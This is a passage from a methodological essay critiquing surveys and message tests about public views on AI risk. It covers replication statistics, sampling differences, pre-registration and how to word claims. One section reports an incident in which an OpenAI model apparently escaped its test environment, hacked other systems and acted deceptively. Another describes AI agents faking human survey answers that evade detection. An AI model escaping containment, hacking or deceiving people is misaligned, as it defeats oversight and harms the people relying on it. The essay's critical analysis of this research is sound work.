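$$S = \frac{\text{variance of the average of } Y \text{ across the values of } X}{\text{total variance of } Y}$$

The index considers each variable alone and averages over everything else, so it resembles a squared raw correlation more than a partial coefficient. It includes associations that run through other variables or result from confounders. It also doesn't indicate which variable affects the other. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounts for a reported 87.7% of the variance in opinions on whether EU regulation is strict enough, and those opinions account for 28.6% of the variance in the fear. The network's only arrow between these variables runs from the fear to the opinion, so the two figures can't both be effects.

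The reported percentages also seem far too large. For support for legal requirements on AI, the top variable is whether people think the EU regulation is appropriate, at 32.9%. The published probabilities allow a direct check:

| View of the EU regulation | Share of respondents | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
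| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

Applying the formula to this table gives about 4.5%, not the reported 32.9%. The same check on exposure to AI in the media gives 1.7%, not 12.3%. Both reported figures are about seven times too high, so the order of the variables may still be right, but the claim that support "depends strongly" on views of the EU regulation is much too strong. About 90% of respondents supported legal requirements, whatever their other views, so there was little variation to explain.

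Even a correct ranking of the predictors would need careful interpretation. Someone who thinks EU regulation isn't strict enough almost certainly wants legal requirements, so the predictor and the outcome overlap in meaning. Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, so many answers about its strictness probably reflected a general attitude to AI.

The ranking also depends on which variables and people the analyst includes. In a second network, the team kept only respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, and replaced several perception questions with themes from open-ended answers. Age then accounted for a reported 85.1% of the variance in opinions on the EU regulation, compared with 0.6% in the full network. Cremaschi and colleagues suggest that removing influential variables exposed a pattern those variables had masked, but the change in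 respondents could also explain the difference.

A score of zero isn't evidence of no effect either. The algorithm omits an arrow when the improvement in fit doesn't justify the added complexity, and the index is exactly zero when no path connects two variables. Worry about misinformation scores 0.0% for support for legal requirements, but the network connects the two only through fear of uncontrollable AI and then opinions on the EU regulation. If the algorithm left out a modest direct link, the ranking would not show it.

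The arrows don't establish what causes what. Cremaschi and colleagues prohibited arrows from attitudes to demographics and voting intention, so the direction from politics to support for regulation is an assumption. Among the concerns, the algorithm put worry about jobs at the start of the chain. But, as in the earlier example of ideology and risk perception, a graph with some arrows reversed often fits the same data equally well. Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their data limit causal conclusions.

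The network's conditional probabilities are more useful for predicting people's views. Respondents who strongly disagreed that AI will make everyday life easier had a 66% probability of seeing it as a risk, compared with 15% among those who strongly agreed. A campaign could use this to find people who already see AI as a risk. But the figures don't show that convincing someone of AI's everyday usefulness would make them less likely to see it as a risk, because seeing AI as a risk may make people doubt its usefulness.

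## Replicating a finding about AI concerns

Most of the checks so far use a single dataset. Another team can also check a finding by repeating the work on the same data or on new data. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* defines reproducibility as getting the same results from the same data with the same analysis. Robustness is getting the same results from the same data with a different analysis. Replicability is getting the same results from new data.

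Each check can expose a different mistake in a claim about what drives AI risk perception. Re-running the code would catch a copying error, such as the probable one in the coefficient that Bullock and colleagues published for encounters with AI. Re-analysing the data shows how much a coefficient depends on the analyst's choices, such as whether to include other kinds of trust in a model alongside trust in government. Collecting new data shows whether a result was an accident of one sample.

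None of these checks shows that a concern affects how people perceive AI risk, because a biased estimate can also replicate. In the earlier example, measurement error made worry about misinformation appear to have an effect when it had none. Nearly every survey of 2,000 people would find the same false effect, and each replication would make the mistake look more credible.

### How often findings hold up

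The best recent evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which checked claims from social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science, its teams reproduced about half of the claims they re-ran precisely, and three-quarters at least approximately. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts re-analysed each of 100 claims, one per study. Only 34% of their analyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result.

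*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 papers, using new data or existing data that the original researchers hadn't used. The replications found a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Low power explains little of the failure to replicate, since the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

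The 49% replication rate also depends on how success is defined. The SCORE team tried thirteen definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Anyone who repeats a study of AI concerns should therefore choose a definition before seeing the results, and the most popular one is a poor choice.

### Why matching lists of significant predictors fails

Suppose two teams each survey 403 people about the same 16 equally important concerns. Each concern has a 24% chance of reaching significance, as calculated earlier, so each team lists about four drivers. A concern on one team's list has only a 24% chance of also being on the other's. On average, the lists share about one concern (16 × 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.9), and about six appear on only one list. The teams would probably conclude that most of the original drivers failed to replicate, although both surveys measured the same thing.

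Counting agreement on "non-drivers" is no better. About nine concerns would appear on neither list, even though they matter as much as the others. A more generous analyst could count them as agreement and say that 10 of the 16 findings replicated.

### Comparing the estimates directly

A better approach is to test the difference between the two coefficients. Say worry about job loss has a coefficient of 0.14 in the original survey and 0.03 in the replication, each with a standard error of 0.049:

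$$z = \frac{0.14 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.049^2 + 0.049^2}} \approx 1.6$$

The p-value is about 0.11, so chance could explain the gap.

*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) advises researchers against judging a replication by whether its 95% confidence interval contains the original estimate. This common shortcut ignores sampling error in the original estimate. With two surveys of equal size, it would indicate a failure about 17% of the time when the true coefficients are identical. It also gave the lowest of SCORE's success rates, 28.6%. For the job coefficient, the replication's confidence interval runs from about -0.07 to 0.13 and excludes the original 0.14, so the replication would seem to have failed. The paper notes that the test of the difference is equivalent to checking whether the replication's estimate lies inside a prediction interval, which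 allows for error in both studies. Here the prediction interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.28 and includes the replication's estimate of 0.03.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the studies agree. If the true coefficient were 0.12 in one population and zero in the other, two surveys of this size would detect the difference only about 41% of the time. An equivalence test on the difference is the right way to show agreement, but van Aert and colleagues recommend it only when both samples are large. After testing the main methods on the sample sizes in SCORE, they concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide.

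With 16 concerns, there are 16 differences to test, and about half the time at least one will probably be significant by chance. The analyst can avoid this by combining the two datasets, letting every coefficient differ between the surveys, and running one joint test of whether any of them differ.

### Pooling the studies

If the two surveys estimate the same thing, a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise survey. The two job coefficients have equal standard errors, so the pooled estimate is their average, 0.085, with a standard error of 0.035 and a p-value of about 0.014.

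Pooling the original and replication estimates works only if nobody chose the concern because its first result was significant. In the 16-concern example, every true coefficient is 0.061, but the ones that reach significance in the original survey average about 0.125. Pooling one of these estimates with a fair replication of the same size gives about 0.093 on average, which is 50% too high. Van Aert and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When the true correlation was zero and the original result had been selected for significance, ordinary pooling overestimated the correlation by up to 0.08, while methods that allow for the selection were off by only about 0.01.

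A simpler solution is to replicate all 16 concerns and pool the original and replication estimates for each, including those that were not significant in the original study. If the original paper reported only its significant coefficients, it is safer to use the replication's estimate alone than the average of the two.

### Small telescopes

A replication can fail to find an effect because the effect is tiny or because the replication was too small. *Small Telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) offers a way to tell these apart. The title compares an underpowered study to a telescope too small to have seen the planet its owner claims to have found. The method tests whether the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting.

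For a correlation in a survey of 403 people, the standard error is about 0.05. An effect has 33% power when it is 1.52 standard errors from zero, which gives

$$r_{33\%} \approx 1.52 \times 0.05 \approx 0.076$$

Simonsohn's rule of thumb is that a replication needs about 2.5 times the original sample, or about 1,000 people here. The standard error of the correlation would then be about 0.032. If the true correlation were zero, a replication of that size would have a 78% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.076. Another survey of 403 people would have only a 45% chance.

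These are some possible results for a replication with 1,008 people:

| Replication's correlation | p-value against zero | p-value for being smaller than 0.076 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.78 | Supports the original finding |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.02 | Too small for the original study to have detected |

The method also works for regression coefficients. In the Clearer Thinking survey, spirituality had a coefficient of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.003, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. A replication would therefore have to show that the coefficient is below about 0.06.

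An effect that the original study couldn't have detected may still be real. In the 16-concern example, the 33% threshold for each coefficient is about 0.074, above the true value of 0.061, so with a large enough replication, we would classify every concern as undetectable by the original survey. This would show only that the original survey was too small to identify individual drivers.

### What has to stay the same

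All these tests assume that the two coefficients measure the same thing. A partial coefficient depends on the other predictors in the model, so a replication with a shorter questionnaire can contradict the original even if public opinion has not changed. If the second team asked about only four of the 16 concerns, each coefficient would rise from 0.061 to about 0.20. With 403 people in each survey, that difference would typically be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. Researchers can correct for this by refitting the original data with only the four shared concerns, which requires either the data or a full table of correlations.

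The answer scale also affects how large an effect appears. In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause harm on both a 5-point and a 10-point scale. Existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on the 5-point scale and 0.31 on the 10-point scale. These increases are 6.3% and 3.4% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, so the headlines appear nearly twice as powerful on the shorter scale.

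People may also answer a question about the overall danger of AI differently before and after seeing a list of 16 harms, so a replication should ask it at the same point as the original study.

A replication that asks identical questions may still get different answers if it samples different people. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, tested this by giving the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 Americans recruited through Ipsos and other survey panels and to 1,510 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users rated the threat from AI 0.30 points lower, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

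Prolific users were also more liberal, more educated and far more likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% against 29%). But adjusting for these differences didn't close the gap in perceived threat. Based on the characteristics the team measured, Prolific users should have perceived slightly more threat than the Ipsos sample, so something else made them less worried.

A difference between the two samples' averages doesn't necessarily change a coefficient. If Prolific users were all 0.30 points less worried but otherwise the same, no correlation would change. The data from both samples are public, so an analyst could fit the same regression to each and compare the coefficients.

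### Separating time from truth

The AIMS survey shows how to measure change by repeating the same question. The Sentience Institute surveyed new samples of Americans in 2021, 2023 and 2024. It says it used the same method in 2023 as in 2021, except for one minor change in wording. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that people were more inclined to see minds in AI in 2023 than in 2021, and had more moral concern for it.

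Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With roughly 1,100 to 1,200 people in each survey, each increase has a p-value of about 0.05, so an analyst who tested each increase separately could easily report "no change" twice. The full rise from 58% to 66% has a p-value far below 0.001.

Public opinion about AI changes quickly enough to affect replications. Pew's "more concerned" share rose 14 points in a year. Someone who repeats a 2023 or 2024 study in 2026 and gets a different answer can't tell whether the original was wrong or people have changed. For example, participants in a 2026 repeat of Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 headline experiments would probably have heard far more about AI catastrophe before reading the headlines. If the headlines then had no effect, the original finding could still be right about 2024.

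One solution is to replicate the finding with a different survey from the same period. SCORE's replications with existing data succeeded about as often as those with new data, although the comparison was imprecise. Another is to ask the original questions again and check whether the average answers have changed. If they haven't, a change in public opinion is a less likely explanation for a different coefficient, but still a possible one, because the relations between answers can change even when the averages don't.

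Some features of a study can't stay the same in a replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the original claim was about. A 2023 question that mentions ChatGPT raises the same problem. A campaign that wants to know what worries people now may not need to solve it, because a well-run 2026 survey measures current worries whether or not the 2023 finding was true.

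### AI-generated answers

A survey repeated in 2026 may also include answers written by AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an AI agent gave coherent survey answers that could pass as human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. They have a point, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested that bots were already in one of its Prolific datasets, but its team now accepts that the markers they used couldn't establish this.

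The most useful estimates of AI-agent responding come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Of the 211 people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Those figures may include people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The samples were also small, so the 6% from 200 Prolific users could be anything from about 3.5% to 10%.

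Other results are broadly consistent with this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by humans, but about 16% of responses from a thirteenth company. People may use AI much more often for just part of a survey. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Surveys that ask people to write down why they worry about AI are therefore more exposed to AI-written answers than surveys with rating scales.

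Survey answers faked by AI agents can make concerns look more closely related than they are. Suppose two concerns correlate at 0.30 among real people, and AI agents rate both one standard deviation higher but otherwise answer like people. The observed correlation is 0.34 if 6% of the answers are fake and 0.44 if 41% are. A replication on the same platform would probably find the same inflated correlation and seem to confirm the original finding.

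Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Removing the flagged answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. But about a quarter of the gap remained, and the data are compatible with a remaining gap of more than 0.8 points, so these results don't show that the tests fully cleaned the data.

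Some survey responses that look AI-generated are ordinary human fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who take surveys for money in a language they barely speak. Their careless answers also distort correlations, so a replication team should decide in advance how to exclude suspicious responses, then report the coefficients with and without them.

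### Making a study easy to check

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. For a study of which concerns drive perceived AI risk, the plan should name the outcome question, every concern and control in the model, the smallest effect that would matter and the rule for excluding responses. Otherwise a team can try several models and report the one with the neatest list of drivers. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. This especially helps null results, which journals otherwise rarely publish. In a sample of 200 papers from the SCORE project, 90% of the claims were significant.

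AI attitude studies vary in how much they preregister. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and documented how their measures changed between studies. The AIMS team preregistered its surveys and compared the 2021 results with its own predictions. Bullock and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not preregister their regression on ideology.

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports how much the results vary. The software package *RobustiPy* can do this for outcomes measured with several survey questions by averaging the answers in every possible combination. Bullock and colleagues' four-statement risk index can be built in 15 ways and their three-statement index of support for bans in 7, giving 105 versions of the link between them, including those that leave out human extinction. The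 choice of controls needs more care, because versions that control for a mediator shouldn't be averaged with versions that don't.

All of this depends on open data, but most papers still don't share theirs. SCORE's teams could reproduce results more often when the journal required data sharing. People still need to do the checking, even with AI tools. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* that AI assistance gave human teams no advantage in assessing whether social science results reproduce.

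Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, so others can investigate why Studies 2 and 3 disagree about the perceived impact of immediate harms. Study 3 participants rated all the statements in random order. If the files record that order, an analyst could keep only each person's first rating, which would approximate Study 2, where each person rated one statement. A drop in those first ratings would suggest that the number of statements explains the conflict. The analyst could also exclude the British half of Study 2, but that would raise the standard error from about 0.15 to about 0.21, so only a large difference between the countries would be detectable.

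## Moving from survey results to messages and policy advice

Even if an analyst has good reason to think that a particular concern makes people see AI as more dangerous, that isn't enough to show that a campaign should talk about it. The campaign's message would also have to change the concern, and a regression doesn't measure how easily a message can do that.

In the first invented survey of 400 people, worry about misinformation had a coefficient of 0.47 and worry about job loss had one of 0.27. Even if both are true causal effects, a message about job loss could raise perceived danger more than one about misinformation. If most people already worry a lot about misinformation, a message about it might raise that worry by only 0.05 standard deviations, while a message about jobs might raise job worry by 0.20. The misinformation message would then add 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.024 standard deviations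 to perceived danger, and the jobs message would add 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054.

Some views are so common that there are few people left to persuade. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans in which about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. A message arguing for liability could still make the issue matter more to people who already agree, but a campaign would have to measure that separately from support.

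Changing one view also may not change the views that correlate with it. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments on the public and political elites. When a message changed people's opinion on one issue, their opinions on related issues changed little or not at all, even among elites, whose opinions are more consistent with each other. They cite an exception in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. None of this research concerned AI, so it only gives reason to doubt that changing one view about AI would change others.

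*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, reports that US workers' fear of losing their jobs to automation is strongly related to many of their attitudes and plans, from preferred tax levels to joining a union. Telling workers how likely their occupation was to lose jobs changed how much taxation and government support they wanted, but left some of their own plans unchanged.

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to a text predicting job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the texts raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences. The second finding is a null result, so concluding that job worries can't change support for a policy would first require checking the confidence interval. The headline of UC Merced's own account, *People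 Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is hard to reconcile with the first finding.

### Testing a message directly

The simplest good test of a message randomly assigns some people to read it and others to read nothing or something unrelated, then asks everyone the same questions. Researchers need the second group to estimate how people would have answered without reading the message.

A test of a message should measure something other than agreement with the message itself. If people read that AI will destroy jobs and are then asked whether it will, their agreement may show only that they read the text. If the campaign is for a law, the survey should ask for people's views on that law.

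Asking people how much their views have changed is also unreliable. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of people reported increased concern after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk. But Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people asked how their attitudes changed often report their current attitude instead. Someone who was already very worried may answer "more concerned", so the 79% may include many people whose views didn't change.

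Toscano and Stone's experiment on political candidates has the same weakness. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position would make respondents more or less likely to vote for the candidate. They advise treating these reports with caution but also call the results "genuine causal estimates". Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people who like a position can still answer "more likely" about a candidate they would have voted for anyway. It would solve this to show some respondents a candidate with no position on AI and ask everyone how they would vote.

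Measuring behaviour is better still, but often impractical. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A team can therefore measure attitudes to choose between two messages, but not to predict how many people will act.

A study of which message works better has to compare the messages with each other. Finding that one beat the control group significantly and another didn't repeats the error of comparing significance labels. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story, and found that the differences in persuasiveness were small on average. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% power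 takes about 1,570 people per message, and detecting the gap of 0.03 between the two invented messages above would take about 17,000. Differences between topics may be larger than differences between formats, but a campaign shouldn't assume they are.

A follow-up some weeks later shows whether the effect lasts, but if half the effect has faded, detecting what remains takes about four times as many people.

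*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment scheduled for June 2026, has several of these features. It randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and independently varies two other factors, which makes 12 groups. Its outcomes include both an opinion (support for AI regulation) and an action (opting in to upskilling).

### "From Catastrophic to Concrete"

The best-known advice on AI messages is probably to talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public pressure for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

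One of their two main sources of data is a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland). In it, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The team sorted respondents into 20 segments using 15 questions that asked people to place themselves between two opposing statements. They recommend two segments as the easiest to mobilise: "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs, and "World Guardians", who worry more about society.

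The other source is a message test of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, has an advantage over ratings because people can't give every message top marks. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

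The paper calls this "experimental validation", but the test had no control group and measured people's judgements of messages, not what the messages did to them. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so some theme has to come last even if every message works. The same ranking could come from any of these invented worlds, where the figures are the share of people who sign a petition:

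| | No message | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages work | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Neither message works | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Extinction works better | 4% | 5% | 7% |

The last row is plausible because people are poor judges of what will persuade them. Across 151 pairs of messages that researchers had tested for actual effects, audience judgements identified the more effective message only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

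A theme's score depends on only three sentences. Mental health scored badly largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was zero. Extinction might have scored better with three different sentences.

The rest of the argument combines several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people worry about AI's effect on jobs and relationships | Survey ratings | The survey is enough |
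| Jobs and children are the best themes for mobilising people | MaxDiff ranking | A randomised test with a control group and a petition |
| Extinction messages make people defensive | Psychological theory from other topics | Randomly assigning extinction messages and measuring avoidance |
| Stories of suicides linked to chatbots raise interest in regulation | Google searches that rose together | Randomly assigning the stories and measuring support for regulation |
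| Two segments are the easiest to mobilise | Clusters of survey answers and civic habits | Randomised message tests within each segment |
| Rules won over everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risks | An analogy with environmental policy | Following what such campaigns actually achieve |

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section, where they say that they lack direct experimental evidence that the psychological theories apply to AI, and that the spillover to catastrophic risks depends on deliberate effort by campaigners. The online summary, Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats the claim that message testing validated the findings but omits these caveats.

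There is still a strong case for their advice. A campaign that wants action needs to get people who are already uneasy to do something, even if it doesn't convince everyone that AI is dangerous, and asking those people what would move them is a reasonable first step. Public anger about chatbots and teenagers could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also apply to far more dangerous systems. People who worry about children wouldn't have to start worrying about extinction for this to happen, so Coppock and Green's results don't count against it. And if the themes differ little in their effects, a campaign loses little by choosing the one that people say they prefer.

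The case for dropping extinction altogether is much weaker. Hou and colleagues tested a packet about catastrophic risk, and it made people more negative about AI's impact on society, so material on this theme can change views. However, the packet was several pages long, and the study didn't compare it with material about jobs or ask anyone to sign anything. The paper also gives a reason for caution about jobs, since focus group participants cared about employment but rarely connected it to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

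The themes also overlap. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN article (Shammas, 2026), opens with a mother who dropped her children off at school, read warnings about human extinction on her phone and stopped dead in the street. Her story could count as either an extinction message or a children message. Public opinion may also have moved since October 2025. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Respondents only rated the risk, so the poll doesn't show that extinction messages now work better, but it is a good reason to repeat the test.

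### A real incident in Engagious's focus groups

Engagious, a consultancy, also recommends starting with present harms, but its 2026 tests suggest a way to make catastrophic risks believable afterwards. The tests were focus groups, not an experiment. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen to a script. Engagious ran both rounds with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

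The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the second round, news emerged of the full extent of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

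The explanation is plausible and fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that vivid, present examples persuade people. It also suggests that catastrophic risk can be made concrete. But the second script differed in other ways too, by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and by arguing that AI is dehumanising rather than that it makes people dumber. The summary gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the change was or whether chance could explain it.

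A proper test would randomly assign people to see no message, a message about present harms, or that message plus either the executives' warnings or the incident. With 1,570 people in each of the four groups, it would need about 6,300 participants. Support for regulation would be a poor outcome measure on its own, because participants in the first round already supported all six proposed policies. It would be better to measure whether people sign a petition, or how highly they rank AI among the issues that affect their vote.

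### A talk about extinction at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey before and after the event.

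Of the attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

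The study had no control group, but little else could have changed people's views in an hour, so the event almost certainly changed the answers. The 40 people who took only the first survey are also unlikely to explain the rise, because their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel it out.

It is less clear what the new answers mean. The paper acknowledges that some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one, and nobody surveyed them again a month later to see whether the change lasted. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The study can't show how the talk would affect people who would not have come, or whether a talk about jobs would have had a larger effect.

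The report that newcomers changed their estimates most also calls for caution. Those who said they had known a little about the arguments raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who said they had known a great deal. But people reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and those surprised by the talk may have concluded that they hadn't known much before. Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

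A future event could randomly offer places to half of the people who sign up, survey everyone that week and again a month later, and compare the two halves.

### Wording a claim to match the design

Many overstated claims need only a different verb. Bullock and colleagues call their trust and risk coefficients "predictive effects", but "predicts" is safer because readers will take "effects" to imply causation.

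| Design | Wording the data support | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| People rate a list of concerns | "Misinformation was rated highest of 16 concerns" | "Misinformation drives fear of AI" |
| Regression on one survey | "Confidence in government regulation predicts support for slowing AI, holding trust in companies and in AI technology constant" | "Trusting the government makes people want a slowdown" |
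| People choose between messages | "People picked jobs messages most often" | "Jobs messages work best" |
| Focus groups | "Participants said the incident made the risk seem real" | "The incident persuades voters" |
| Before and after, no control group | "Estimates were 6 points higher after the talk" | "The talk convinced people" |
| Random assignment with a control group | "The headlines raised concern by 0.3 points" | "Concern about extinction is rising" |
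| Random assignment and an equivalence test with a threshold set in advance | "The effect was smaller than 0.2 points" | "There was no effect" |

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk is "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics". In their results, however, it ranked fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds and worst or second-worst in most other groups. The data support this statement instead: "When 1,063 Americans chose between 18 messages about AI in October 2025, the three about extinction had the lowest average score, although young adults ranked them higher."

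The Clearer Thinking report says that longer descriptions of AI concerns "made no difference to how concerned people are". A better version is: "People who read longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4. The true effect could be zero and is probably smaller than 0.3." The 0.3 figure depends on the standard deviation assumed earlier.

Anyone who meets a claim about what worries people, or what will persuade them, can ask a few questions before repeating it or acting on it:

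1. Who answered, and when? Visitors to a talk about extinction aren't the general public, and a ranking from 2025 may be out of date.
2. Did some people, chosen at random, see no message? If not, the study can't show how much the message changed.
3. Did the survey ask what people think, or how they believe they have changed?
4. If the claim comes from a regression, what did the analyst hold constant, and does the raw correlation point the same way? For trust in government, it didn't.
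5. If the claim is "no effect", how large an effect could the study have missed?
6. Does the advice concern the thing that the study measured? An official who reads that people worry about losing jobs to AI still doesn't know whether they want retraining, a tax or a limit on automation.
7. Would the people who ran the study have published the opposite result? If they campaign on the issue or sell advice about it, a published plan from before the data came in is the best reassurance.
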